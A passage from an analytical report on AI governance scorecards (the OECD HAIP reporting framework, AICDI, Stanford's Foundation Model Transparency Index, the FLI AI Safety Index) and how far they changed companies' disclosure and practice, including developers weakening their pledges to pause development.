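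The reports themselves are poor evidence of whether companies changed their practices. Most organisations described their governance without separating what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described programmes of "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies say how their processes have changed over time and whether the framework contributed to those changes. This is a sensible suggestion for future reports, and it confirms that the first reports usually left this information out.

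According to Alliancy, Yasushi Masaki, a deputy secretary-general of the OECD, said at the launch of version 2.0 of the framework that companies were increasingly formalising their risk management, governance and internal controls. That may well be true, but it would probably be true without the framework too, because large customers, new laws and the spread of AI agents all give companies reasons to do so.

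Change should be easier to see in the 16 organisations that filed in both years, but the OECD changed the questionnaire in between, which makes it hard to interpret new answers about, for example, AI agents. Among the 31 organisations that filed between June and September 2026, 26 build or use agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Twenty of them described specific practices for identifying the risks, and 16 explained how they dealt with agents throughout a system's life. Only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach, and one of those eight had fewer than ten employees. A company that described such practices in 2026 but not in 2025 may have introduced them in response to the framework or because it had started to use agents, or it may already have had them and reported them only when asked.

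There is little sign yet of companies copying one another. The interviewees had looked at other companies' reports, since several remarked on how much the detail varied. Bogen and colleagues heard that organisations use the reports to find out how others handle risk, but the study names no practice that one company took from another's report. Outside pressure also seems weak. One interviewee told Ema and colleagues that the scheme could become a strong driving force if shareholders and institutional investors recognised and valued it, which suggests that in 2025 they did not. Others said that the framework was poorly understood even inside their own organisations.

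Salesforce, which has filed in both years, is more enthusiastic. A post on the OECD's website that sets out the company's view, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, credits the framework with making AI governance less fragmented. Salesforce could gain both that benefit and a competitive advantage without changing how it tests its products.

### "Ranking or recognition?"

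On 3 June 2025 the three academics met most of their interviewees at the University of Tokyo, along with government officials and other experts. The academics presented criteria for evaluating HAIP reports, with a sample ranking, and several participants objected strongly.

*Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, a summary on the OECD's website, reports that participants worried a simplistic ranking would distort incentives, discourage companies from taking part, and turn the reports into a performance. Several felt that publishing even a modest report deserved praise. The academics largely agreed, and proposed treating a report as a kind of credit for openness and leaving audits to a separate scheme. The OECD recorded a similar objection, that ranking could "penalise honesty".

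These fears match the theory that companies with patchy records stop disclosing when critics attack them for what they admit. But they are predictions from people whose own work was about to be graded, and we don't know how many would have done what they predicted. A company that sells to banks and has told them about its HAIP report might find it awkward to withdraw over a mediocre rank.

A sample ranking of those first reports would also have been a bad one because the reports did not describe the same kind of thing. Of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues read, 13 covered company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight took the point of view of an AI developer, six took that of an AI user, and the rest mixed the two or did something else. Microsoft's report was 60 pages long and Anthropic's was ten. A grader could have given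 Microsoft more points for length alone, or fewer because its report took more work to read.

Flexibility helped bring companies in. Interviewees liked the loose definition of an "advanced AI system" because it included small models and products built on another company's model. But when writing their answers, many could not tell what some questions were for or how much detail to give, and a few wanted a page limit.

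About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, and some of these gave a link instead of an answer. This makes it hard to compare companies and even harder to track changes over time. If a company answers a question in 2025 with a link to its safety policy and rewrites the policy in 2026, a reader who follows the old link will find the new text instead of the original answer. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than their resources allowed and steered readers towards documents they had already polished. This happened even though the repository did not rank companies. Journalists, regulators and competitors may read a repository whether or not it gives grades.

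Companies want to see how they compare with similar organisations, and some would like an easier way to do it. But as Bogen and colleagues point out, companies may resist changes that would expose gaps between themselves and their peers. A company with strong practices, however, gets little credit if readers can't tell its report from a weaker one.

The tick-boxes in version 2.0 should help with this. They let the OECD count how many organisations report a given practice, and the free text shows how each one carries it out. They also make it much easier for a critic to rank the filers unofficially, by counting ticks. In 2025 that required reading several hundred pages and making a judgement about each answer.

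### AICDI and the meaning of silence

The HAIP framework contains long answers from a few dozen organizations that volunteered to report. AICDI covers 2,972 companies with short answers, and most of these companies use AI in their business without developing advanced models. A language model compiles the AICDI entries from public documents, and companies can then correct them.

Its first results, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO published in *Responsible AI in practice*, show low rates of disclosure. Some 44% of the companies (roughly 1,300) publish an AI strategy. Only 12% (roughly 360) report a policy to ensure human oversight of their AI systems, and 72% report no assessment of their AI's impact.

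The 88% of companies that published no policy on human oversight of AI include some that have one, so the figure does not show that 88% let their AI systems run without oversight. If every reported policy is real, the share of companies that have one is between 12% and 100%. The upper end is implausible, but the dataset alone cannot rule it out.

The gap between having a policy and publishing it matters even more for measuring change. Suppose 30% of companies have an oversight policy and 40% of those publish it. AICDI would report 12%. If the scheme then made companies more aware that investors look for such a policy, and 60% of those with one published it two years later, AICDI would report 18%. The reported figure would have risen by half even though no company had changed how it oversees its AI.

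Letting companies correct their entries makes the data more accurate, but it also makes it harder to compare companies that take part with those that don't. A participating company can point analysts to a policy that the language model missed, or supply one that was never public, while the entry for a company that ignores the invitation stays the same. Participants may therefore appear to have better governance than non-participants even if the two groups are identical. Anyone comparing them to judge the scheme would have to use the entries from before the corrections, or collect the same evidence for both groups.

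AICDI has published only one wave so far, which gives a baseline but doesn't measure the scheme's effect. The Foundation's older survey of how companies treat their workers, the Workforce Disclosure Initiative, has had repeated rounds. Unlike the HAIP framework, AICDI holds data on companies that never volunteered, and there are enough of them to make an experiment possible if AICDI continues.

The private scorecards that participants receive are the part of AICDI most likely to change what a company does, because they show where it falls short of others. Like the HAIP questionnaire, they might bring a gap to the attention of somebody who can close it. They could equally go to a sustainability team that uses them to improve next year's disclosures. The published percentages don't show which of these happens.

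### How far to trust volunteers' accounts

Companies that choose to describe their AI governance in public probably have more of it to describe. They may also have been improving it already, and the person who persuaded the company to file may also have been pushing for clearer responsibilities. Companies would then credit the questionnaire with a change that was already under way. They could do so honestly, because somebody who has just spent weeks coordinating six departments will naturally associate the better coordination with the report.

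Only 11 of the 19 filers were interviewed, which added a second round of selection. Ema and colleagues write that "many" interviewees mentioned internal benefits, but give no number. If "many" means seven of the eleven, the share of all 19 filers that benefited could be as low as 37%, if none of the other eight did, or as high as 79%, if all of them did. Those eight included all the smallest filers, which may well have had the most to learn from the questionnaire and the fewest staff to answer it.

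The setting may have encouraged politeness. The people interviewed had written the reports, so they were judging their own work. The opening speaker at the Tokyo meeting was Yoichi Iida, an official at Japan's communications ministry and one of the main people behind the Hiroshima process, so participants were probably reluctant to dismiss the process there.

But the interviewees also complained, and their complaints deserve more weight than their praise. The interviewees had no obvious reason to invent confusion about the questions, and the 24 reports show that companies clearly interpreted the questionnaire in different ways. Self-reports are also good evidence about motives and workload, so we can believe a company that says it filed to reassure its business customers, or that the work was a burden on its staff.

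Companies' statements after filing are much weaker evidence about its effects. The claim that filing improved coordination would be more convincing if even one company had published two versions of its procedure for reporting a dangerous model to senior management, the one in place before the questionnaire arrived and the one that replaced it, with the date of the change.

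## Transparency scores for AI developers, 2023 to 2025

The Transparency Index is a check on companies' own accounts, because outsiders have scored what developers disclose in three separate years. In the second edition, developers published a good deal of information they had never released before. The average score dropped sharply in the third edition, mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies.

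### How the researchers score a company

CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, runs the index with academics from several other universities. They score developers of foundation models, large AI models that other products can build on, and judge each on a single "flagship" model. The score is how many of 100 yes/no questions, called indicators, the developer's disclosures satisfy. In the first two editions, 32 indicators covered what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 35 covered how the company distributes it and how people use it. All indicators count equally, so publishing a log of changes to the model earns as many points as publishing the results of a risk evaluation.

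For the October 2023 edition, the researchers searched for documents that ten companies had published by mid-September. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 85% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to contest their scores. All ten replied, and eight contested about nine scores each, gaining 1.25 points on average.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method changed in the second edition. The researchers kept the 100 indicators and the standard for earning a point, but asked each developer to write a report addressing every indicator. This saved the researchers a long search and reduced the risk that they would miss something. It also let companies earn points by publishing information for the first time. Contesting a score became a discussion over several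 weeks, by email and video call, during which a company could gain a point by releasing more information. Companies also began choosing which model to treat as their flagship, so they could have picked the one they had documented best.

In 2025, seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote reports for six others from public sources, using an AI agent to help search. After seeing their initial scores, companies clarified or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

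### The scores

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint developers), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |

IBM's score rose from 64 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history. IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, and it satisfied six indicators that no other company did. It also disclosed that the model had cost about $10 million to build. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of sample answers the researchers had sent out, so IBM clearly wrote its report with the graders in mind. The paper declares that Stanford CRFM has partnerships with IBM and Google, and says they did not affect the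 results.

xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did not write reports. Four of their 14 points came from things all 13 companies publish: terms of use, a change log, and rules about who may use the model and for what.

Six companies appear in every edition:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
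| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

All six rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Meta and OpenAI went from the top two places in this group to the bottom two. We might have expected them to defend those places if companies were competing hard for rank. The 2025 paper suggests that the biggest developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. The three highest scorers in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. That fits the theory that companies disclose to win customers, although Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

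### What developers published for the first time

The 2024 reports are the most direct evidence that the index affected disclosure. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators each, meaning information they had not made public before the exercise. Some of it was too vague to earn a point, but the rest added 14.2 points to the average score. Without those points, the average would have been about 44 instead of 58.

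Much of the new information was specific. Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, which the researchers had already scored in 2023. AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha earned roughly half of their points from new information. OpenAI's only addition was an explanation that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

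The companies wrote these reports for the index, so they are unlikely to have published all of this at the same time without it. But some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they had taken part because customers were asking about transparency, so the index was not the only influence.

It is less clear that being ranked prompted the companies to disclose more. Eight of the 14 companies had also received a public score in 2023. If embarrassment over a low score had driven the new disclosures, those eight should have scored well above the other six in 2024, but they averaged only about one point more. The comparison is rough, since the other six could read the 2023 results and knew that they would soon be scored too. Four of the six also released their models openly, and such developers tend to score higher. Still, the result suggests that a direct request for a report, with 100 precise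 questions, may explain much of the new disclosure. The same questions could be sent without scoring the answers, but nobody has tried this, so we don't know how many companies would respond.

The 2025 exercise also produced some new disclosures, including on how companies protect their models from theft. An earlier study of companies' voluntary commitments to the White House had found that 11 of 16 had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures. The paper partly credits the index, because some of these companies disclosed their measures during the exercise, but the two studies covered different sets of companies.

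### Why the average fell in 2025

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the results, presented them as evidence that the industry was withholding key information. The paper itself lists a real loss of transparency as only one possible cause of the fall in the average score, alongside changes in the companies, the indicators and the reporting method.

The change of companies can be worked out from the published scores. The unrounded average fell by 17.2 points, from 57.9 to 40.7:

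- Five developers from 2024, which had averaged 62.6, were no longer in the index. Removing them takes the 2024 average down by 2.6 points.
- The nine that remained fell from 55.3 to 49.2, a drop of 6.1 points.
- Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall average down by another 8.5 points.

So about 11 of the 17 points came from scoring different companies. The 2024 average was also inflated because only companies that wrote a report were scored. The researchers approached xAI that year, but it sent no report and so did not lower the average, though they scored it anyway in 2025.

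Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers approached sent reports (74%). In 2025, 7 of 23 did (30%). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this sort of transparency did not suit a business with corporate customers, and a third said its staff were too busy.

A company that doesn't write its own report usually gets a lower score. Those that wrote one in 2025 averaged 54, while those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. To test whether the second group was simply more secretive, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on something anyone can find, such as a change log or a downloadable model. The companies that wrote reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the others 3.5. The second group does seem to be somewhat more secretive, but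 the gap is much narrower than in the full scores. Much of the remaining difference in the full scores probably reflects information that only the companies could supply.

This matters for the nine returning companies too, because Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, though Anthropic did discuss its scores with the researchers at length. The average score of the seven that wrote reports in both years fell only from 56 to 54. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, but the other five all fell, and the median dropped from 56 to 41.

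The indicators also changed. Of the 100 used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, and nine were unchanged. Many became stricter. A developer could previously earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, developers had to name only their five largest sources of data, and could sometimes earn a point by explaining that a supplier held the missing information. The new indicators probably lowered scores overall, but the size of the effect is unknown because the researchers did not publish scores for the 2024 models on the 2025 indicators.

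The nine unchanged indicators offer the fairest test of whether companies really retreated. The paper used them to compare companies' answers over time, but it did not publish a combined score for them. Its examples do show that some companies disclosed less:

- AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data in 2024 and no longer did. It also stopped publishing the energy use and carbon emissions of training.
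- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and in 2025 named nobody.
- Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2, the model scored in 2023 and 2024, but released none for Llama 4.
- Mistral's flagship in 2024 was a model that anyone could download. In 2025 it was one that Mistral kept to itself.

The paper links such retreats to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Anthropic described the information behind 27 indicators as proprietary. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods.

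Some of the fall was therefore real, particularly at Meta, OpenAI and Mistral, which lost 29, 14 and 37 points. But the drop from 58 to 41 greatly exaggerates how much the typical company's transparency fell. Treating the entire earlier rise from 37 to 58 as a change in companies' behaviour would be just as misleading, because the method and the set of companies also changed then.

### Subjects that stayed opaque

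Developers have said little about their training data in any edition. In 2023 no company disclosed who had created its data or whether the data was under copyright. In 2024 only the developers of StarCoder, the joint project that scored 85, did so. Companies earned 20% of the available points for letting outsiders inspect the data in 2023 and 7% in 2024. In 2025 they averaged 15% for basic facts about the data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned nothing. Developers have a reason to stay silent, since disclosure could expose them to lawsuits over copyright or privacy.

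Companies have disclosed almost as little about the effects of their models after release. They earned 11% of the available points on this topic in 2023 and 15% in 2024, when no company disclosed which industries or groups of people its model affected. The 2025 score was 29%, but most of the questions were different.

Scores for computing power were less consistent. They rose from 17% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, largely because companies published new information, and then fell to 26% in 2025. A company can disclose the computing power used for one model but not for the next.

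Within a subject, developers also tend to disclose what takes the least work and carries the least legal risk. In 2024, 12 of the 14 companies described their models' risks, but only five earned the point for evaluating unintended harms such as bias, and only four for evaluating deliberate misuse. We would expect this pattern if a public score gives companies some reason to disclose, but not enough to outweigh the risk of a lawsuit or months of extra work.

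The researchers expected companies to disclose more about training data in 2026, because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of it. Stanford CRFM does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December. If training data scores improve, the law will be a more likely explanation than the index.

### What a higher score says about practice

The index is fairly good evidence about disclosure, especially where the researchers recorded which facts a company had published for the first time, but much weaker evidence about practice. AI21 Labs' score for Jurassic-2 tripled between 2023 and 2024, but the company had trained the model before the first edition came out, so more careful training cannot explain the increase.

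A few indicators do depend on practice, since a company can't honestly publish the results of a risk evaluation it never ran. In 2025, four of the 13 companies earned the point for publishing such results. But the score doesn't distinguish a company that started testing to earn the point from one that had tested for years and only then published its results. Companies also earn the point whatever the results show about the model's safety.

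The 2025 paper reports one change inside companies. In 2024, some developed processes for preparing their reports, which could make future disclosure easier. Bommasani and colleagues had found that getting lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree on what to disclose was a major obstacle, particularly at large companies. But neither edition gives an example of a safety test or a delayed release that resulted from the index.

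The index would be most likely to change practice where a company lacked the information the researchers wanted. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they lacked it and that producing it would be expensive. If one of them had begun to measure something in order to answer, the index would have changed that developer's practices as well as its disclosures. AI21 Labs and Writer both disclosed their models' carbon emissions for the first time in 2024, but the published results do not show whether they calculated the figures for the index or already had them.

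## Safety grades and the commitments companies later weakened

The FLI Index is more ambitious than the Transparency Index because its panel judges how well each company manages danger as well as what it discloses. The Future of Life Institute describes its aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Since the first edition in December 2024, companies have adopted a few of the index's less demanding recommendations. But in July 2026 the panel found that the four companies with the highest grades had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if it became too dangerous.

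### How the panel arrives at a grade

FLI's staff collect public evidence about each company, such as model cards, safety frameworks, news reports and scores on outside safety benchmarks. They also send the companies a survey (34 or 35 questions since 2025) about matters that companies rarely publish, such as how employees can report dangers and how the company uses its models internally before release. The staff then sort the evidence under indicators (37 in the latest edition) in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

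Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match the reviewer's expertise. FLI describes what each grade should mean but sets no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer might base a governance grade mainly on whistleblower protection and another on the company's legal structure. FLI converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

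FLI rounds these scores down to letter grades, so a tiny change can lower a company's grade. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, and its grade dropped from C+ to C. If four reviewers graded a domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if just one of them had given it a B- there instead of a C. FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

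This discretion makes the index harder to game than a checklist, because a company can't predict how much a particular document will affect its grade. It also means a company can do what the panel asked without getting a better grade.

FLI's own views also matter when interpreting its grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that FLI has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Since December 2025, one indicator has recorded whether a company endorsed FLI's own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. It is one of ten indicators in its domain, so it probably affects grades very little, but it measures agreement with FLI's policy rather than how a company tests its models.

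### The grades from December 2024 to July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies, and all six have appeared in every edition since. One of them, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now calls itself Z.ai.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
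| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| *Companies answering the survey* | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

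The leading companies' scores rose most between the first two editions, when FLI also changed its method most. Anthropic gained 0.51 points overall. At least 0.33 of that came from the information sharing domain, where its grade rose from D+ to A-. FLI had rebuilt that domain between the two editions, moving lobbying elsewhere and adding indicators such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. Much of Anthropic's apparent improvement may therefore reflect changes in what FLI measured.

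Changes in method probably also explain much of the next change in scores, when DeepSeek rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and Z.ai from 0.62 to 1.12 in less than five months. For that edition, FLI began giving reviewers a summary of Chinese AI regulation so that they would not penalise Chinese companies for relying on laws where American companies publish voluntary policies. Two reviewers also joined, one of them the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing. DeepSeek then lost most of its gain in 2026.

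The December 2025 and July 2026 editions allow the fairest comparison, because FLI kept all 35 indicators and six of the seven reviewers had served on the previous panel. It added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in July, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Only Meta improved, from sixth place to fourth.

xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. It had answered the survey in all three earlier editions and did not answer this time. Its grades fell furthest in information sharing, where answering the survey counts directly, and in governance, where the survey supplies much of the evidence about whistleblowing. So xAI's overall grade may have fallen partly because it told FLI less. One company's silence can't tell us whether it stopped cooperating because it expected a bad grade.

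Mistral, the French developer, entered the index in 2026 and came last with a score of 0.33. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that business customers can adapt the models and add their own safety controls. It also said that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk.

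The complaint has some merit, since one indicator rewards developers that stop users from removing safeguards, which is much harder once anyone can download the model. But it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since Meta has also released its models' weights and did publish one. In its reply, Mistral disputed the criteria and did not mention any plan to meet them.

### Which recommendations companies adopted

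The Future of Life Institute (FLI) adds recommendations for each company to its grades, so readers can later check whether the company followed them. In July 2025, FLI said the recommended changes could raise a company's grade "with relatively modest effort". It asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish a full whistleblowing policy, covering how staff can report a danger and how the company will protect them from retaliation.

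At that point only OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, which it released in October 2024, two months before FLI's first edition. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* links that decision to a public row about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, which appeared to require staff to seek permission before taking concerns to regulators.

Anthropic was the next to act. In its autumn 2025 survey, FLI asked companies with a private policy why they kept it private. Anthropic replied that it expected to "share more publicly in the near future" (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and it published a policy that December.

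The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for whistleblowing policies, describes Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. Staff can report anonymously, and reports go to the executive responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the system works, a promise no other leading developer had made publicly.

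Anthropic promised to publish its whistleblowing policy after FLI recommended it, and then did so, which is consistent with the index having had an effect. But Anthropic's survey answer did not credit the index, and other influences also favoured publication. AIWI launched a campaign for publication in July 2025, the same month as FLI's recommendation, though the two were hardly independent because AIWI has helped FLI research whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers gives publishing such a policy as an example of good practice. Anthropic had also endorsed a Californian law with whistleblower protections, which was about to take effect.

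Most of the change was in disclosure, because Anthropic already had a private policy. The promise to monitor the system could change practice if Anthropic carries it out. By July 2026, none of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published a full policy, although Google DeepMind and Meta had shared details in the survey or published related material.

OpenAI has since updated its own whistleblower policy. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* says the update follows Anthropic's steps and could put pressure on other companies. Rivals do seem to watch each other's whistleblower policies, though they could do so without a ranking.

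The panel's advice on safety frameworks had a similar result. In July 2025 FLI told xAI to improve its draft framework and told Z.ai to publish the one it had promised at the Seoul summit. By December xAI had published a final version, after campaigners had criticised it for missing its own deadline, but a year later Z.ai still had none. Publishing did not raise xAI's grade for safety frameworks, which stayed at D+ and then fell to D in 2026. Reviewers found that the document gave nobody clear authority to act when a model crossed a danger threshold, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

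FLI's clearest influence has been on who answers its survey. In 2024 OpenAI refused to take part, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only referred FLI to documents they had already published. FLI lowered the grades of companies that did not engage by one step in the domain that covered transparency. OpenAI answered in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in December 2025, and Meta in 2026, after FLI specifically recommended that it do so. Since the survey exists only because of the index, we can be fairly sure the index caused these disclosures.

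Max Tegmark, FLI's president, went further, telling Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies' willingness to answer showed that they cared. He has an interest in saying so, and companies can discuss a survey question without changing their practices. Still, they could learn from answering the survey in the same way as from the HAIP questionnaire.

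Companies have mostly not followed FLI's harder recommendations. In July 2025 FLI asked every company to publish a first concrete plan, however imperfect, for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without such a plan. A year later the best grade for existential safety was still only D+, and the panel found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies. In December 2025 FLI told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their danger thresholds measurable, and it repeated the advice to all three in 2026.

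### Praise did not preserve good practice

In July 2025 the index's panel praised Anthropic, the top-ranked company, as the only one to have run trials with human participants on biological risks. Such trials compare how well people do with and without a model's help, so they can show whether the model would make an attacker more capable. By December the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic had run no such trial for its latest risk assessments. In 2026 it found that no company had run one on the model under review.

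The panel had also praised Anthropic for not training its models on users' data, but by December 2025 Anthropic had begun to train on their conversations by default.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for both changes. Human trials are slow, for example, and a company may prefer to put its effort into other tests. But a manager would have learned little about either practice from the grades. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment rose from C+ to B in the same edition that criticised the missing trial, then fell back to C+ in 2026. Its grade for current harms, which includes privacy, fell from B- to C+ and then recovered. When a panel combines many indicators into one letter, a company can abandon a practice that reviewers admired and make up for it on others.

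### Other scorecards of the same companies

SaferAI's ratings are narrower and more exact. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks.

That gap is some evidence against the theory that companies compete for rank. Even the highest scorer could have gained 17 points by matching commitments that rivals had already published. Some of those commitments would be expensive to honour, which may be why companies didn't adopt them. But if companies were competing hard for a high rating, or learning quickly from each other's documents, we would expect the best framework to score closer to 52%.

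The 2025 study of companies' commitments to the White House instead measured whether companies had publicly shown that they kept promises they had already made. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments from July 2023 onwards, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The researchers scored each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, because most of the companies had disclosed nothing about it.

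The researchers scored the companies only once, so the study can't show whether scoring led any of them to do more. It does suggest that a very public promise to the US government was not enough by itself to make companies report on how they were keeping it.

Zach Stein-Perlman ran another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, a detailed assessment of what leading developers were doing to avert catastrophes. FLI still uses its record of companies' safety research, and adds newer work because Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025. Scorecards need constant upkeep to put pressure on companies, because a company that weakens a promise in February won't get a lower grade on a scorecard last updated the previous September.

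### The pledges to pause

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. By then, Anthropic had ranked first in all three editions of the institute's AI Safety Index, the latest published less than three months earlier.

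Anthropic's main justification, according to GovAI, is a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic argues that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. On this view, pausing alone would not remove the danger from other companies' models, and the most careful company would have less influence over what happened next.

Accounts differ on how firm the old pledge was. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. An Anthropic employee concedes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company has moved away from "hard commitments". The employee expects some people to be upset, and adds that the policy always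 allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, though it was easy to get a different impression.

Other companies made their safeguards conditional earlier. OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, and to announce any adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if other developers adopted similar ones. The panel judged in 2026 that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had retreated from its own.

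One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers objected that if every company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has served on every panel, said in the Future of Life Institute's announcement that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The panel wants companies to treat a pause as a red line regardless of what competitors do.

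Anthropic and its critics agree that competition is the problem, but disagree about whether one company can do any good by stopping first. Anthropic's argument also helps explain why a safety grade had so little effect here. A developer that pauses alone for six months could lose customers and researchers to its rivals, which would matter more than any plausible change in its grade.

Grades for safety frameworks hardly changed between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic's rose from C+ to B-, even though it had dropped its best-known pledge during that period. The reviewers liked the new framework's detail on thresholds and outside review. Meta's grade rose from D+ to C-, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Anthropic would still have come first if its grade in this domain had been a full letter lower, because that would have lowered its overall score by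 0.17 points and it led OpenAI by 0.38.

A high rank did not protect the pledges, but the grades never put companies under much pressure to keep them. A scorecard that required a unilateral pause pledge for any grade above a D would have been a stronger test of whether ranking works. It might also have persuaded companies to keep the written pledge while planning to change it if the time to pause ever came.

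We also cannot infer from the weakened pledges what the companies would have done without grades, because the index included all the leading Western developers and left no similar ungraded companies to compare them with. Without public scrutiny, Anthropic might have abandoned its pledge sooner or replaced it with something vaguer. Removing a pledge about future practice also does not cancel any test that the company is already running. The harm from removing it will become clear only if a developer reaches a point where the old policy would have required it to stop.

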